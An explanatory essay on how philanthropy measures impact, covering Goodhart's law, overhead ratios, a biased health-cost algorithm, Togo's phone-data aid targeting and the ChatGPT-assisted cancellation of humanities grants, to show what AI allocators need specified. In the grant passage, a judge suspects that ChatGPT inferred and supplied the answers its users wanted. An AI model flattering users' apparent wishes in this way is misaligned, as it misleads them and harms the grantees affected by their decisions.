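# What impact measurement in philanthropy teaches about specifying objectives for AI allocators

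## Allocators, objectives and the rise of impact measurement

Impact measurement is the practice of estimating how much good a charity, grant or public programme does, usually in numbers that let a funder compare one use of money with another. Foundations, aid agencies and charity evaluators have produced such numbers for several decades, and funders use them to help decide who receives money. Anyone who builds an AI system to score grant applications or select aid recipients also has to specify what a good result is, as funders have long tried to do.

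An *allocator* is a person, institution or AI system that divides a limited budget or other resource among candidates. A foundation officer with forty applications and money for six is an allocator, and so is a ministry that chooses which households receive cash. An allocator's *objective* is the stated quantity or rule it uses to judge whether one division is better than another.

### The allocation problem

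Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, build the problem from three ingredients. The population is a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ stands for the features an allocator can observe about a person (survey answers, say) and $y$ for the outcome that matters, such as household consumption, which the allocator usually cannot observe when it has to choose. A utility function $u(y, a)$ gives the value of serving a person with outcome $y$ ($a = 1$) or not serving them ($a = 0$). A capacity limit $\alpha$ is the share of the population that the programme can serve. A policy $\pi$ turns each person's features into a probability of being served, and the best policy solves

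$$\max_{\pi:\,\mathcal{X}\to[0,1]} \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[u(y,\pi(x))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[\pi(x)] \le \alpha .$$

In words: find the rule with the highest average utility that serves no more than a share $\alpha$ of people.

Real grantmaking is more complicated, because a foundation chooses amounts as well as recipients and its candidates write their own applications. But the formula separates choosing $u$ from learning $\pi$, two jobs that people tend to confuse. Once somebody has fixed $u$, a statistician can learn a good $\pi$ from data, but data on $x$ and $y$ cannot determine $u$. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues list well-specified goals among the things a planner must bring to the analysis.

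Their Ethiopian case shows how much that choice matters. Many cash programmes select households with a *proxy means test*: field staff ask a short set of questions, a statistical model uses the answers to predict how poor each household is, and the households predicted to be poorest qualify. The researchers simulated such a programme using a 2015 survey of 4,694 Ethiopian households that recorded both the answers and actual consumption. An interview cost $13 and a transfer was worth $100, in dollars adjusted for local prices. The planner could spend the next dollar on interviewing more households or on paying more of them.

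Under the first objective the planner counted the poor households that received a transfer, $u(y,a) = a\cdot\mathbf{1}\{y \le \bar{y}\}$, with $\bar{y}$ the poverty line. A typical programme, with interviews for 20% of households and transfers for 5%, already split its money efficiently, and the best plan for a growing budget expanded both together. The second objective, standard in development economics, assumes that extra money matters more to poorer people:

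$$u_b(w,a)=\frac{(w+ba)^{1-\rho}-w^{1-\rho}}{1-\rho}$$

Here $w$ is a household's consumption, $b$ is the size of the transfer and $\rho$ is the rate at which the value of money falls as people get richer. The researchers set $\rho = 3$, so a small transfer to one household counts about eight times ($2^3$) as much as the same transfer to a household with double the consumption. Under this objective, the same programme was spending too little on interviews, and much of any starting budget should have gone to data collection. The programme could also have done better by giving larger transfers to fewer households.

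Only $u$ had changed, and either version would fit the mission statement "help the poor". The result comes from a simulation in one country, and the researchers warn that such conclusions depend on local data and costs. Changing $u$ could shift the answer in a different direction elsewhere, but a planner there would still have to choose between the two functions.

### From inputs to impact

The first of those objectives counts poor households that received money but has no term for what the money did for them. Evaluators describe this kind of gap using a chain of five links: inputs, activities, outputs, outcomes and impact. *The Development of Social Impact Measurement*, by Hazenberg and Paterson-Young, takes the chain from a 2014 report by a European Commission expert group.

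Suppose a charity spends $50,000 on reading tutors for children who have fallen behind at school. The money and the tutors' time are inputs, and the lessons are the activity. A hundred children complete the course, which is an output. At the end of the year, sixty of them read at the level expected for their age, which is an outcome, a change in people's lives. *Impact* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the funding. The expert group named four corrections that the evaluator subtracts from the outcome: deadweight (change that would have come anyway), alternative attribution (change that other people brought about), displacement (harm the programme causes elsewhere) and drop-off (gains that fade). If forty of the sixty children would have caught up without a tutor, correcting for deadweight reduces the impact to twenty children and raises the cost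 per success from $833 to $2,500, before the other three corrections are applied.

A second charity with the same budget teaches a hundred children who are much further behind. Thirty reach the expected level, but five would have done so without a tutor, so its impact is twenty-five. The two charities have equal outputs, and the first has twice the outcomes, but the second has more impact. An allocator that ranks by outcomes therefore funds the wrong charity, even with accurate data. It needs to know how many children would have reached the level without a tutor, which is the hardest figure to get because nobody can observe the same children both with and without one. Hazenberg and Paterson-Young acknowledge that organisations rarely carry out the whole sequence because they lack money, knowledge, staff and time.

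### Why funders rely on proxies

Parents who pay for a tutor can hear whether their child reads better, and can stop paying if not. When a donor pays instead, the family may know that the lessons are useless but has no payment to withdraw, and the donor receives an annual report. Donors therefore do not automatically learn of bad results, and a charity can keep raising money for a failing programme as long as they like what they hear. In *Philanthropy by the Numbers*, the sociologist Horvath (2024) quotes Patty Stonesifer, who ran the Gates Foundation in its early years, on this lack of feedback: "I sometimes miss the marketplace". To make up for it, funders use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they care about.

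Allocators have used several proxies for impact. The overhead ratio, the share of a charity's spending that goes to administration and fundraising, appealed to donors because anyone could work it out from the accounts, though it describes only inputs. In the 1990s the World Bank and the World Health Organization popularised the disability-adjusted life year, which adds years lost to early death to years lived in poor health, the latter weighted by severity. This let health planners compare malaria with blindness in one unit. Late in the same decade a Californian fund, REDF, began to express its grantees' results in money as a "social return on investment", while the Robin Hood Foundation in New York compared housing with early education by benefit-cost ratios. GiveWell, a charity evaluator founded in 2007, models how much good each programme does per dollar and uses the estimates to recommend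 a short list of charities. Under payment by results, a government or funder pays a provider only when agreed outcomes occur. A social impact bond adds private investors, who cover the costs up front and recover their money from those payments.

The later metrics are further along the chain from input to impact, and they affect funding more directly. A donor may glance at an overhead ratio, but under a payment-by-results contract the measure determines how much is paid. Horvath reports that by 2008 half of American foundations regularly carried out formal evaluations of their grantees, as did 84% of those with more than $400 million in assets.

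Horvath counts much of this as a loss. In the early 1970s some reformers hoped that evaluation would make foundations answer to the public, but funders came to use it mainly to hold grantees to account. As funders increasingly rewarded results that grantees could prove with numbers, political advocacy and community building tended to decline. He grants that numbers also restrain a funder's whims and favouritism, which is a serious advantage. In the allocation problem, his complaint is about what people leave out of $u$. An allocator that follows its objective faithfully has no reason to fund anything missing from it.

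Philanthropists will soon have more money to allocate. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that the AI company Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, which would be worth $100 billion if the company is valued at $2 trillion when it goes public. The foundation that controls its rival OpenAI holds a stake worth about $130 billion. Olson expects the new donors to look for measurable impact.

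### Goodhart's law

*Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it is meant to measure once decisions depend on it. The economist Charles Goodhart first observed this in monetary policy in 1975. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind it. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal $G$ but cannot observe it, and so accepts every option whose metric $M$ exceeds some threshold $c$. A proxy means test and a foundation's cut-off score both have this structure.

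*Regressional* Goodhart arises from measurement error alone. If $M = G + \text{noise}$, the options with the highest $M$ tend to have both high $G$ and lucky noise, so on average their $G is lower than their $M$. A foundation that funds last year's ten best performers will include some charities that merely had a good year. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

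*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selecting on a metric leads to extreme cases where its usual relationship with the goal no longer holds. The metric may have been a simplification that fitted only ordinary cases, or a different process may govern the extremes. For example, a low overhead ratio may go with thrift among ordinary charities, but a charity with no overhead at all spends nothing on bookkeeping.

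In *causal* Goodhart, the regulator's intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Children in homes full of books tend to read well, so a donor ships books to homes without them. The number of books rises but reading does not improve, because the parents' habits had produced both the books and the good reading in the original homes.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires other people with their own aims. For example, an employment charity that earns a fee for each job placement might hire its own trainees for a week to collect the fee. Manheim and Garrabrant use the story of a bounty on cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them, though they treat it more as legend than history.

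The distinctions matter for AI because the four mechanisms have different triggers. Regressional and extremal effects need only selection, so they will affect an AI allocator even if no applicant learns how it scores applications. They get worse with *optimisation pressure*, meaning how hard and how widely an allocator searches for options that score well. A system that drafts and scores forty thousand possible grants searches much further into the region where high scores come from error than a programme officer who reads forty applications. Manheim and Garrabrant single out AI as the field where such effects are especially critical because of this. Adversarial effects start when applicants can work out what the allocator favours.

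### What AI does in grantmaking

How far this applies today depends on how much of the decision funders have handed over to AI systems. A system may *assist* by gathering and checking information for a person who then makes the decision. It may *rank* the options, which determines which ones the person looks at first, or at all. Or it may *decide*, in which case its output determines where the money goes unless someone intervenes.

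Surveys from 2025 found that many foundations used AI casually but very few used it to choose grantees. The Johnson Center's *Artificial Intelligence and Philanthropy* cites a Center for Effective Philanthropy survey of 215 foundation leaders, which found some use of AI at 81% of foundations but systematic use across the organisation at only 4%. Mika (2025), in *Will AI soon be reviewing your grant applications?*, reports a survey of 529 American foundations by the data organisation Candid, in which 1% used generative AI to screen applicants or help choose whom to fund, and 97% did not. Another 3% expected to start within a few years and 19% said maybe. The 1% may be an overestimate, since the one current user who left a comment described grant summaries and reports on trends. Funders that have published details since these surveys have gone further.

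Coefficient Giving, the large American funder formerly named Open Philanthropy, is among the most open about its methods. Webster (2026), in *How We Use AI to Speed Up Our Work*, describes three tools from May 2026. Grant Copilot, which a member of the farm animal welfare team built on Anthropic's model Claude, collects information about a proposed grant, drafts the write-up and prepares the grantmaker for the team lead's review. A second tool takes a grant idea and produces a rough estimate of its scale or cost-effectiveness. In biosecurity, the researcher Damon Binder runs many AI agents in parallel to compile research reports, and estimates that this makes the work five to ten times faster. Webster, who leads the funder's adoption of AI, says the models still make things up, write badly and can leave staff feeling faster than they are. He also predicts that within twelve months the organisation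 will have agents with their own computers and staff accounts, and that colleagues will treat them like remote co-workers.

People at Coefficient Giving still make the decisions, but the calculation tool matters because it is used when an objective is first turned into a number. Although a grant investigator reviews the tool's output, someone who corrects a draft estimate starts from the draft's choice of what to include, and may never ask the questions they would have asked if they had started from scratch.

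GiveWell uses AI mostly to look for mistakes. Its staff put more than 70,000 hours a year into research, and they have trained a model that catches errors in cost-effectiveness spreadsheets under human oversight. GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2026) describes a more ambitious trial, from May to September 2025, in which one AI summarised recent literature on a programme and another criticised GiveWell's analysis of it. *GiveWell’s AI red-teaming limitations aren’t a model problem* reports that only about 15–30% of the criticisms were useful. It blames the single-pass set-up, and its author built a six-stage alternative. Even if only one criticism in five identifies a real flaw, the exercise could still be worthwhile for a reviewer with time to discard the rest, but an allocator that acted on every criticism would do badly.

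AI can also rank proposals against each other. Stanford Impact Labs, a university funder of social research, receives more than 70 letters of interest a year and shortlists about 15. Its paper *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* reports that staff first had AI agents analyse each proposal separately, but the results were too vague to guide a decision. They then asked the agents which of two proposals was stronger, for over a thousand pairs, and used an Elo algorithm, as in chess ratings, to turn the wins and losses into a full ranking. The exercise took two days and cost about $200, compared with roughly $3,000 for the usual first round. In a test on more than 200 past applications, the AI ranking was about as good as the funder's generalist reviewers at identifying the proposals it eventually backed. Staff still review every proposal.

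British data are less encouraging. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) had six models score 2,267 research proposals from 2023 and compared the models' rankings with the original reviewers' using rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The best model, with ten scores averaged per proposal, had a correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average score. Its correlation with individual reviewers was 0.19, slightly below the reviewers' weak correlation with one another, 0.24.

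It did much worse against the panels that met later, with agreement of 0.14 with individual members, compared with 0.38 among the members themselves. Some of the members' agreement arose because they saw the reviewers' scores before giving their own. The models received only two sections of each application, and confidentiality rules limited the team to models that could run offline, which were much weaker than the best available in 2026. The figures are better treated as a lower bound on what current systems can do.

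Both tests used past human choices as the standard, so a system that scores well has learned to agree with reviewers. Neither study can show whether the proposals a system prefers went on to change more lives, and funders have mostly not tested their own reviewers on this either. In the chain's terms, the standard for these rankers is a decision about inputs. That may be acceptable for a tool meant to save reading time, but it is a weak basis for letting the tool decide what to fund.

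There are few examples of foundations letting AI make funding decisions. The research funder "la Caixa" uses language models to flag weak proposals for rejection, subject to a quick human check. A ChatGPT review of American humanities grants in 2025 preceded a wave of cancellations. *We’re building grantmaking AI public funding infrastructure* (April 2026) describes automatic triage of applications as a future possibility. In September 2026, the British charity Trussell received what it called the country's first donation made entirely through an AI agent, but the donor still chose the amount (Civil Society, *UK’s first donation made entirely through AI agent received by Trussell*, 2026).

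In direct cash transfer programmes, by contrast, a model's prediction can decide whether a family gets money. These programmes reached 1.36 billion people in 2020, by a count that Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues cite, and many of them select households by proxy means test. The model behind such a test may be a simple formula with a couple of dozen questions, far cruder than anything at Coefficient Giving or Stanford, but a family whose predicted consumption is above the threshold still gets no money.

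## Choosing what to count

Households that apply for cash have no record of past results, so a proxy means test predicts their need instead. An allocator choosing among charities can also count what each charity spends, what it delivers or how its clients fare. Each measure has advantages, but the one closest to the funder's aim is usually the slowest and most expensive to collect.

### Inputs, outputs, outcomes and predicted need

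Inputs such as spending are easy to count because charities already keep accounts. A funder can look up last year's spending in minutes, and auditors make it risky to invent figures, though a charity has some freedom in how it classifies its spending. But spending doesn't measure results, since a tutoring charity spends the same $50,000 whether or not its lessons work.

Counting outputs requires someone to keep a register, and the figures arrive within weeks. They show whether a programme took place, which a funder on another continent cannot assume. Outputs can be enough when earlier research has established what they lead to. Randomised trials have found that insecticide-treated bed nets reduce child deaths, so a funder of nets learns a good deal from how many families sleep under one. A new reading course has no such research behind it. The weakness of outputs is that the organisation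 being judged usually keeps the register.

Outcomes are much closer to what the funder wants, but somebody must find the children a year later and test them. The outcomes of a programme that prevents heart disease may take decades to appear, and the funder will have made many more grants by then. Outcomes also change for reasons unrelated to the programme. They are hard for a charity to fake if an outsider measures them, but tutors who mark their own pupils' reading tests can easily falsify the results.

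Predicted need is available before any money is spent, so it is useful for deciding whom to help. The model must be trained on survey data, but each further prediction costs little. Predicted need doesn't measure whether the help works, and the people in greatest need are not always those who gain most from a given programme.

### The overhead ratio

The overhead ratio, the share of a charity's spending that goes to administration and fundraising, succeeded largely because it is quick and inexpensive to use. Most large American charities file a public tax return, Form 990, that divides their spending into programmes, management and fundraising, so a donor can compare thousands of charities without contacting any of them. Charity Navigator, founded in 2001, based its first star ratings entirely on such financial data, and a charity that spent less on overhead could earn more stars. The BBB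 Wise Giving Alliance, which accredits charities, asks them to spend at least 65% of their budget on programmes.

But overhead includes much of what makes a programme work. Suppose the tutoring charity, whose impact is twenty children, spends $5,000 of its $50,000 on administration. It then hires a part-time data manager for another $5,000. It can now afford to teach only 89 children instead of 100, but it learns which lessons fail and drops them, and its impact rises to twenty-seven children. The cost per success falls from $2,500 to about $1,850. The overhead ratio, however, doubles from 10% to 20%, so a donor who ranks charities by overhead would rank this one lower.

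*The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle* (Gregory and Howard, 2009) describes how such rankings affect a whole sector. Donors start with unrealistic ideas of what it costs to run a charity. Charities feel pressure to conform, so they spend too little on overhead and underreport what they do spend. The low figures reinforce donors' beliefs, and the next charity faces a stricter standard. Gregory and Howard, who worked at the consultancy Bridgespan, found charities with broken computers, staff without the training they needed, and furniture so worn that movers refused to carry it.

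There is good evidence of the misreporting. Four well-regarded youth charities reported overhead of 13% to 22%, but Bridgespan examined their books and put the true range at 17% to 35%. Gregory and Howard also cite a study of more than 220,000 tax returns in which over a third of charities reported no fundraising costs and one in eight reported no management costs. Some of those zeros may be accurate, since a charity funded by government contracts has little need to solicit donations. But Krishnan, Yetman and Yetman (2006) concluded in *Expense Misreporting in Nonprofit Organizations* that at least some were false, and that charities using an outside accountant were less likely to misreport. Charities often don't need to lie outright to understate their overhead. If a fundraising letter includes health advice, accounting rules can allow the charity to record part of the postage as public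 education.

*Avoiding Overhead Aversion in Charity* (Gneezy, Keenan and Gneezy, 2014) reports a field experiment that showed how strongly donors respond to overhead. An education charity wrote to 40,000 people who had previously given to similar causes, randomly divided into four groups of 10,000. One group received a standard appeal. The other three also learned that a private donor had given $10,000. The first of these was told that the gift was seed money for the project, the second that it would match new donations, and the third that it would cover all the overhead, so every further dollar would go to the programme.

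| Letter | Share who gave | Total raised |
|---|---|---|
| Standard appeal | 3.36% | $8,040 |
| Gift used as seed money | 4.75% | $13,220 |
| Gift used to match donations | 4.41% | $12,210 |
| Gift used to cover overhead | 8.55% | $23,120 |

The project and its costs were the same in every letter. The letter that said overhead was already covered raised 75% more than the seed-money letter, although the two differed only in which donor's money notionally paid the administrators. This makes it hard to argue that donors use the overhead ratio to find efficient charities. They seem to want their own money to reach the cause directly, and a charity can satisfy that wish by finding someone else to cover its overhead.

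In 2013 Charity Navigator, the BBB Wise Giving Alliance and GuideStar, a publisher of charity tax returns, argued in an open letter to American donors, *The Overhead Myth*, that overhead is a poor measure of a charity's performance. Charity Navigator had already added governance and transparency to its ratings, and from 2020 it introduced separate scores for results, leadership and culture. It still counts programme spending, but gives full marks on that item to any charity that spends at least 70% of its budget on programmes, so a charity gains nothing there by cutting overhead from 25% to 5%.

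The raters kept the ratio because it catches some abuse. In *America's Worst Charities* (2013), the Tampa Bay Times and the Center for Investigative Reporting identified fifty charities that had paid nearly $1 billion over a decade to the companies that solicited their donations. Investment in management can't plausibly justify those payments, and a donor could have seen them in the tax returns. Even the open letter called the ratio useful at the extremes, for finding fraud and bad management.

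Even there, the overhead ratio works only if charities report honestly. In 2015 the US Federal Trade Commission and all fifty states accused Cancer Fund of America and three related charities of misusing most of the $187 million they collected from donors. According to the complaint, the charities had also reported more than $223 million in donated goods, which made their overhead look small. A very bad ratio is a reasonable reason to investigate a charity, but a good one is weak evidence of anything.

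### Health spending as a measure of need

An algorithm can inherit a convenient measure in the same way. Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nurses and easier appointments. Places are limited, so health systems use software to predict who will need the most care. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product at a large teaching hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

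The software predicted each patient's medical costs over the following year. Costs are an attractive target because insurers record them for everyone in the same unit, and sick people tend to cost more. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified for the programme automatically. The software did not use race as an input.

At that cut-off, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. The software scored patients by predicted spending, and Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because unequal access to care and lower trust in doctors meant that they received less treatment. The model correctly predicted this lower spending and so gave them lower scores. A simulated rule that selected equally sick patients regardless of race raised the Black share of those who qualified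 automatically from 18% to 47%.

A developer running the ordinary test, which compares the software's predictions with actual costs, would have found little wrong, because for any given score the predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. The fault appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with patients' health, using diagnoses and laboratory results such as blood pressure and blood sugar.

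They then trained new models on the same patients, changing only the quantity to be predicted. Among the 3% of patients with the highest scores, 14% were Black when the model predicted total cost and 27% were Black when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Working with the manufacturer on a national sample of 3.7 million patients, the researchers found that predicting a combination of health and cost removed 84% of the measured disparity in illness, without requiring a new kind of data or a more sophisticated algorithm.

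A count of diagnoses is still a proxy for need, and it has a milder form of the same weakness, since a person who never sees a doctor has no diagnoses. Cost was an easy first choice for the hospital because it correlates with need across the whole population. But it failed for people whose needs doctors had not treated, and programmes like this one are run partly to reach those people.

### Phone records as a measure of poverty

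During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government of Togo had to find poor people quickly without a national register of household incomes. Its cash programme, Novissi, first paid informal workers in and around the capital. When the government and the charity GiveDirectly extended it to the countryside, they used satellite images to identify the hundred poorest cantons (small districts) and phone records to choose people within them.

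*Machine Learning and Phone Data Can Improve Targeting of Humanitarian Aid* (2022) describes how Aiken, Bellue and colleagues built the phone model. They surveyed several thousand people by phone about their living conditions and matched the answers to their records of calls, texts and mobile data. The model learned which patterns of phone use went with poverty. The researchers could then score every subscriber in the country without visiting anyone, and the programme sent money to the phones of those it selected.

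Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, criticises the method and reports its accuracy. The programme aimed to reach the poorest 29% of people. In the rural evaluation, 47% of the people it selected were in that group (*precision*). It also selected 47% of the group (*recall*), and so missed 53% of the people it was meant for. The two figures match because there were as many places as people in the target group, so each place that went to a better-off person left out a poor one.

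That figure means little unless we know how the alternatives would have done. The table applies the error rates Nowak reports to a hundred people, of whom the programme can pay twenty-nine. The random draw is a simple calculation added for comparison.

| Method of selection | Share of the poorest 29 missed | Number of them reached |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 71% | 8 |
| The government's geographic options | 55–67% | 10–13 |
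| Phone records, as used | 53% | 14 |
| Fully calibrated proxy means test | about 37% | 18 |

The proxy means test would have done best, but it required a register that Togo did not have and could not have built during an emergency. Its 37% may also be optimistic. Nowak cites a review of 42 poverty-targeted schemes in 25 countries in which none missed fewer than 44% of the people it was meant to reach, although such rates depend on the share of the population each scheme covers. Of the methods Togo could use in 2020, phone records were the most accurate, but they reached only about one more poor person in twenty-nine than the best geographic option.

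Nowak concludes that machines have so far done little better than people at targeting, and considers the error rates unacceptable. That is a fair judgement on what poor families deserve, but it is a weaker reason for rejecting phone data in 2020, because the geographic options would have left out more of those families. Paying everyone in the chosen cantons would have removed this kind of error but cut each payment by more than two-thirds on the same budget.

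The error rates also leave out some people, because a phone survey can interview only people with phones. Applicants needed both a SIM card and a voter card to register, so anyone who lacked either one could not be paid, however poor they were. The programme's true exclusion rate was therefore probably higher than 53%.

### A chatbot's labels and the humanities grants

Cost and phone use at least had a known statistical relationship with need. In 2025 American officials sorted grants by a quantity they had not defined. That April, after a review that used ChatGPT, the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the federal agency that funds historians, museums and libraries. The grants were worth over $100 million. McMahon (2026), the federal judge who heard the resulting lawsuits, describes what happened in *Opinion and Order Granting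 Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, drawing on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

President Trump had ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities rated the connection to DEI of each grant awarded since January 2021 as low, medium, high or not applicable. Two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the president had set up to cut spending, then took over the review. One of them, Justin Fox, used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated not applicable.

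Fox gave ChatGPT short project descriptions from a spreadsheet and asked about each one, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and fit in 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither official read the grant applications.

*DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that ChatGPT flagged 1,057 of 1,163 descriptions, or 91%. ACLS, a federation of scholarly societies that sued the government, gives the total as 1,162 (ACLS, 2026), which leaves the percentage unchanged. The museum in the title wanted a new heating and cooling system to protect its collection. ChatGPT flagged the grant on the grounds that better preservation would help to give "greater access to diverse audiences". It also flagged an edition of ancient Roman laws and the digitisation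 of old Boston Pops concerts.

McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred which answers its users wanted and supplied them. Even if it hadn't, the words "at all" in the question could explain much of the result. Almost any cultural project has some relation to diversity or inclusion, since museums and libraries exist to let people in. Applicants probably also had reason to emphasize diversity and inclusion, because the law that created the NEH directs it to support work reflecting the diversity of American culture. ChatGPT's answers were also inconsistent. Rogelberg counts eleven proposals for heating and cooling equipment, and ChatGPT flagged two of them.

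ChatGPT's answers went into a spreadsheet, and people decided what to do with them. The American Historical Association (2026), another plaintiff, says that officials used ChatGPT's list instead of the one NEH staff made. McMahon found that Fox had merged the two. The NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that ChatGPT had produced any of the rationales. In an email that Rogelberg quotes, he asked DOGE to spare grants whose stated rationale showed no connection with DEI, called many of the projects "harmless", and noted that DOGE also wanted to cancel grants to reduce the deficit. Fox and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh refused his request.

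The label had less effect on which grants were cancelled than it appeared to. Officials listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared about 40. McMahon counts 1,057 that they cancelled because of a supposed link with DEI, which leaves roughly 400 that they cancelled without one. Cavanaugh confirmed under oath that a yes was enough to lose a grant, but a no gave little protection. By Rogelberg's figures, 106 descriptions were not flagged, and officials kept only 42 grants. A perfectly accurate classifier would have changed the stated reasons for many cancellations, but it might have saved few grants with these officials in charge.

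In court the government argued that any sorting by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing, and that Fox had used the answers only as an intermediate step. McMahon rejected this, writing that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument". Officials had selected the tool, written the question and set the criterion, and the government could not point to one case in which Fox had disagreed with a rationale and kept the grant. The government also argued that it may choose what to subsidise. McMahon replied that Congress had not barred funding for such subjects, and had told the agency to give particular regard to scholars and institutions that had "traditionally been underrepresented". The officials' objective therefore penalised something the law had told the agency to favour.

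On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The order requires the government to withdraw the termination notices, but not to pay the money immediately. The government appealed on 6 July and must comply with the ruling while the appeal proceeds, according to ACLS.

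McMahon reasoned that officials had acted unlawfully by cancelling grants because of the views they thought the projects expressed, whether or not they had identified those views correctly. A careful definition of DEI would have helped avoid mistakes like those about heating systems, but it would not have made the criterion legal. Anyone who asks an AI system to classify things has to justify the category as well as the accuracy of the sorting.

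### A test for a candidate measure

Before an allocator adopts a measure, it helps to ask who could raise the measure without advancing the aim. Nearly any measure can rise this way, so asking who could cause it is more informative than asking whether it can happen.

A charity can raise its reported share of spending on programmes by reclassifying a salary as programme spending. Because the charity controls this figure, the funder should have someone else check it or give the charity less reason to alter it, as Charity Navigator did by awarding full marks to every charity above 70%. A patient's medical costs can rise because of better insurance or higher hospital prices, with no change in health and no intention to mislead. Auditing the bills would not help, because they may all be correct. The allocator has to predict something other than costs, as Obermeyer and colleagues showed.

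In the humanities review, an official looking for grants to cancel could change how many counted as "related to DEI" by phrasing a question more or less loosely. Checks on applicants cannot catch an allocator that changes its own measure. Someone with no stake in the result has to set the definition in advance and then test it on cases where the right answer is already known, such as a dozen grants for heating systems.

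## Putting different benefits on one scale

Even a sound measure covers only one kind of benefit. A funder that pays for both mosquito nets and school places can count the deaths it averts and the years of schooling it provides, but it cannot tell from those counts alone which grant did more good. To compare the grants, it needs a *weight*, a number for how much one kind of benefit is worth relative to another.

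Many funders would rather not write such a number down, but they use one anyway. GiveWell (2025) points out that anyone who chooses one programme over another ranks their outcomes at least implicitly. Leaving the ranking implicit can waste money. Suppose nets avert a death for every $5,000 spent. In March a funder puts $100,000 into nets and turns down a charity that could provide schooling at $100 a year. That makes sense only if averting a death is worth more than 50 years of schooling. In June the funder gives another $100,000 to a charity that provides schooling at $250 a year instead of buying more nets, which makes sense only if averting a death is worth less than 20 years.

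Together the two grants avert 20 deaths and provide 400 years of schooling. If the funder had backed the cheaper school charity in March and nets in June, it would have averted the same 20 deaths and provided 1,000 years of schooling. No view about the value of a life can justify losing the other 600 years. Each decision may have seemed reasonable at the time, but the funder would have seen the conflict between them if it had written down how much schooling it considered equal to averting one death.

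### Social return on investment

One common solution is to give each outcome a money value. A *social return on investment* (SROI) analysis adds up these values for a programme and divides the total by the cost.

Funders might pay a bakery $100,000 to train twenty people who have been homeless. An evaluator would list the outcomes, find a price for each, and deduct the share that would have happened anyway.

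| Outcome in one year | Price | Gross value | Would have happened anyway | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people in steady jobs | $12,000 in extra earnings | $120,000 | One half | $60,000 |
| 40 fewer emergency hospital visits | $1,000 saved per visit | $40,000 | One quarter | $30,000 |
| 15 people with more confidence | $2,000, the price of a course of counselling | $30,000 | One third | $20,000 |

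The net value is $110,000 a year. The evaluator assumes that the benefits last two years and discounts later money by 5% a year:

$$\frac{110{,}000/1.05 + 110{,}000/1.05^2}{100{,}000} \approx 2.05$$

The bakery can now tell donors that every dollar produces $2.05 of social value, but this figure assumes that confidence is worth what a counsellor charges, and nobody knows whether it is. Another evaluator might price confidence by asking how much extra income would raise a person's life satisfaction by the same amount, and surveys might suggest $13,000 a year. Using that price would double the net value to $220,000 a year and raise the ratio to 4.09. A rival charity with a ratio of 3 would then rank below the bakery instead of above it, even though neither programme had changed.

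The method came from REDF, the Californian fund. REDF's parent foundation published a first version in 1996, and REDF's staff rebuilt it between 1998 and 2000. In *Social Return on Investment*, Emerson, Wachowicz and Chun divided value into economic, socio-economic and social. They did not think social value, such as the benefit of living in a more just society, could be reduced to money. They therefore limited the ratio to socio-economic value, such as the public money saved when somebody moves from welfare into work.

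Readers often overlooked that limit. *SROI Act II* (Gair, 2009), a reassessment for REDF, reproduces the fund's report on a San Francisco cleaning business that employed 66 people with mental health problems and other barriers to work. The report estimated that an investment of about $303,000 had created $57.7 million in value, a ratio of 190 to 1. Less than half a million dollars of that came from the business itself. Gair explains that the returns in such reports were mostly savings to government, because REDF could not reliably price most other results. The reports also described gains in self-esteem and housing, but readers tended to look at the ratio. She urged funders to "set aside the fantasy" of a common unit and to compare costs with several kinds of result side by side.

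The economist Daniel Fujiwara argued in *The Seven Principle Problems of SROI* (2015) that SROI has no stated theory of value, so it is unclear what its total measures. The bakery's total, for instance, adds a worker's earnings to a hospital's savings and a counsellor's fee. Conventional cost-benefit analysis starts from such a theory, usually that a benefit is worth what people would pay for it. Defenders such as Jeremy Nicholls, who co-wrote the standard British guide to SROI, see the method as closer to accounting. They think it should help managers improve a service and answer to the people it affects, so its figures need only be good enough for the decision at hand.

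That is a reasonable defence if the bakery compares this year with last year at the same prices, but it doesn't help a funder ranking two charities whose evaluators chose different prices. One funder Gair mentions, the Robin Hood Foundation, avoids this problem by having its own staff judge every grant by its estimated effect on the living standards of poor New Yorkers. This works because everyone involved has accepted a single aim. Under that aim, an excellent after-school club that does little to reduce poverty will probably lose its grant.

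Gair's side-by-side comparison suits a board that can discuss the columns. But when the board chooses, it applies weights that nobody has written down. An AI allocator asked to turn the same columns into a ranking also needs weights. If the people who deploy it don't supply them, it will use whatever weights it acquired in training.

### GiveWell's moral weights

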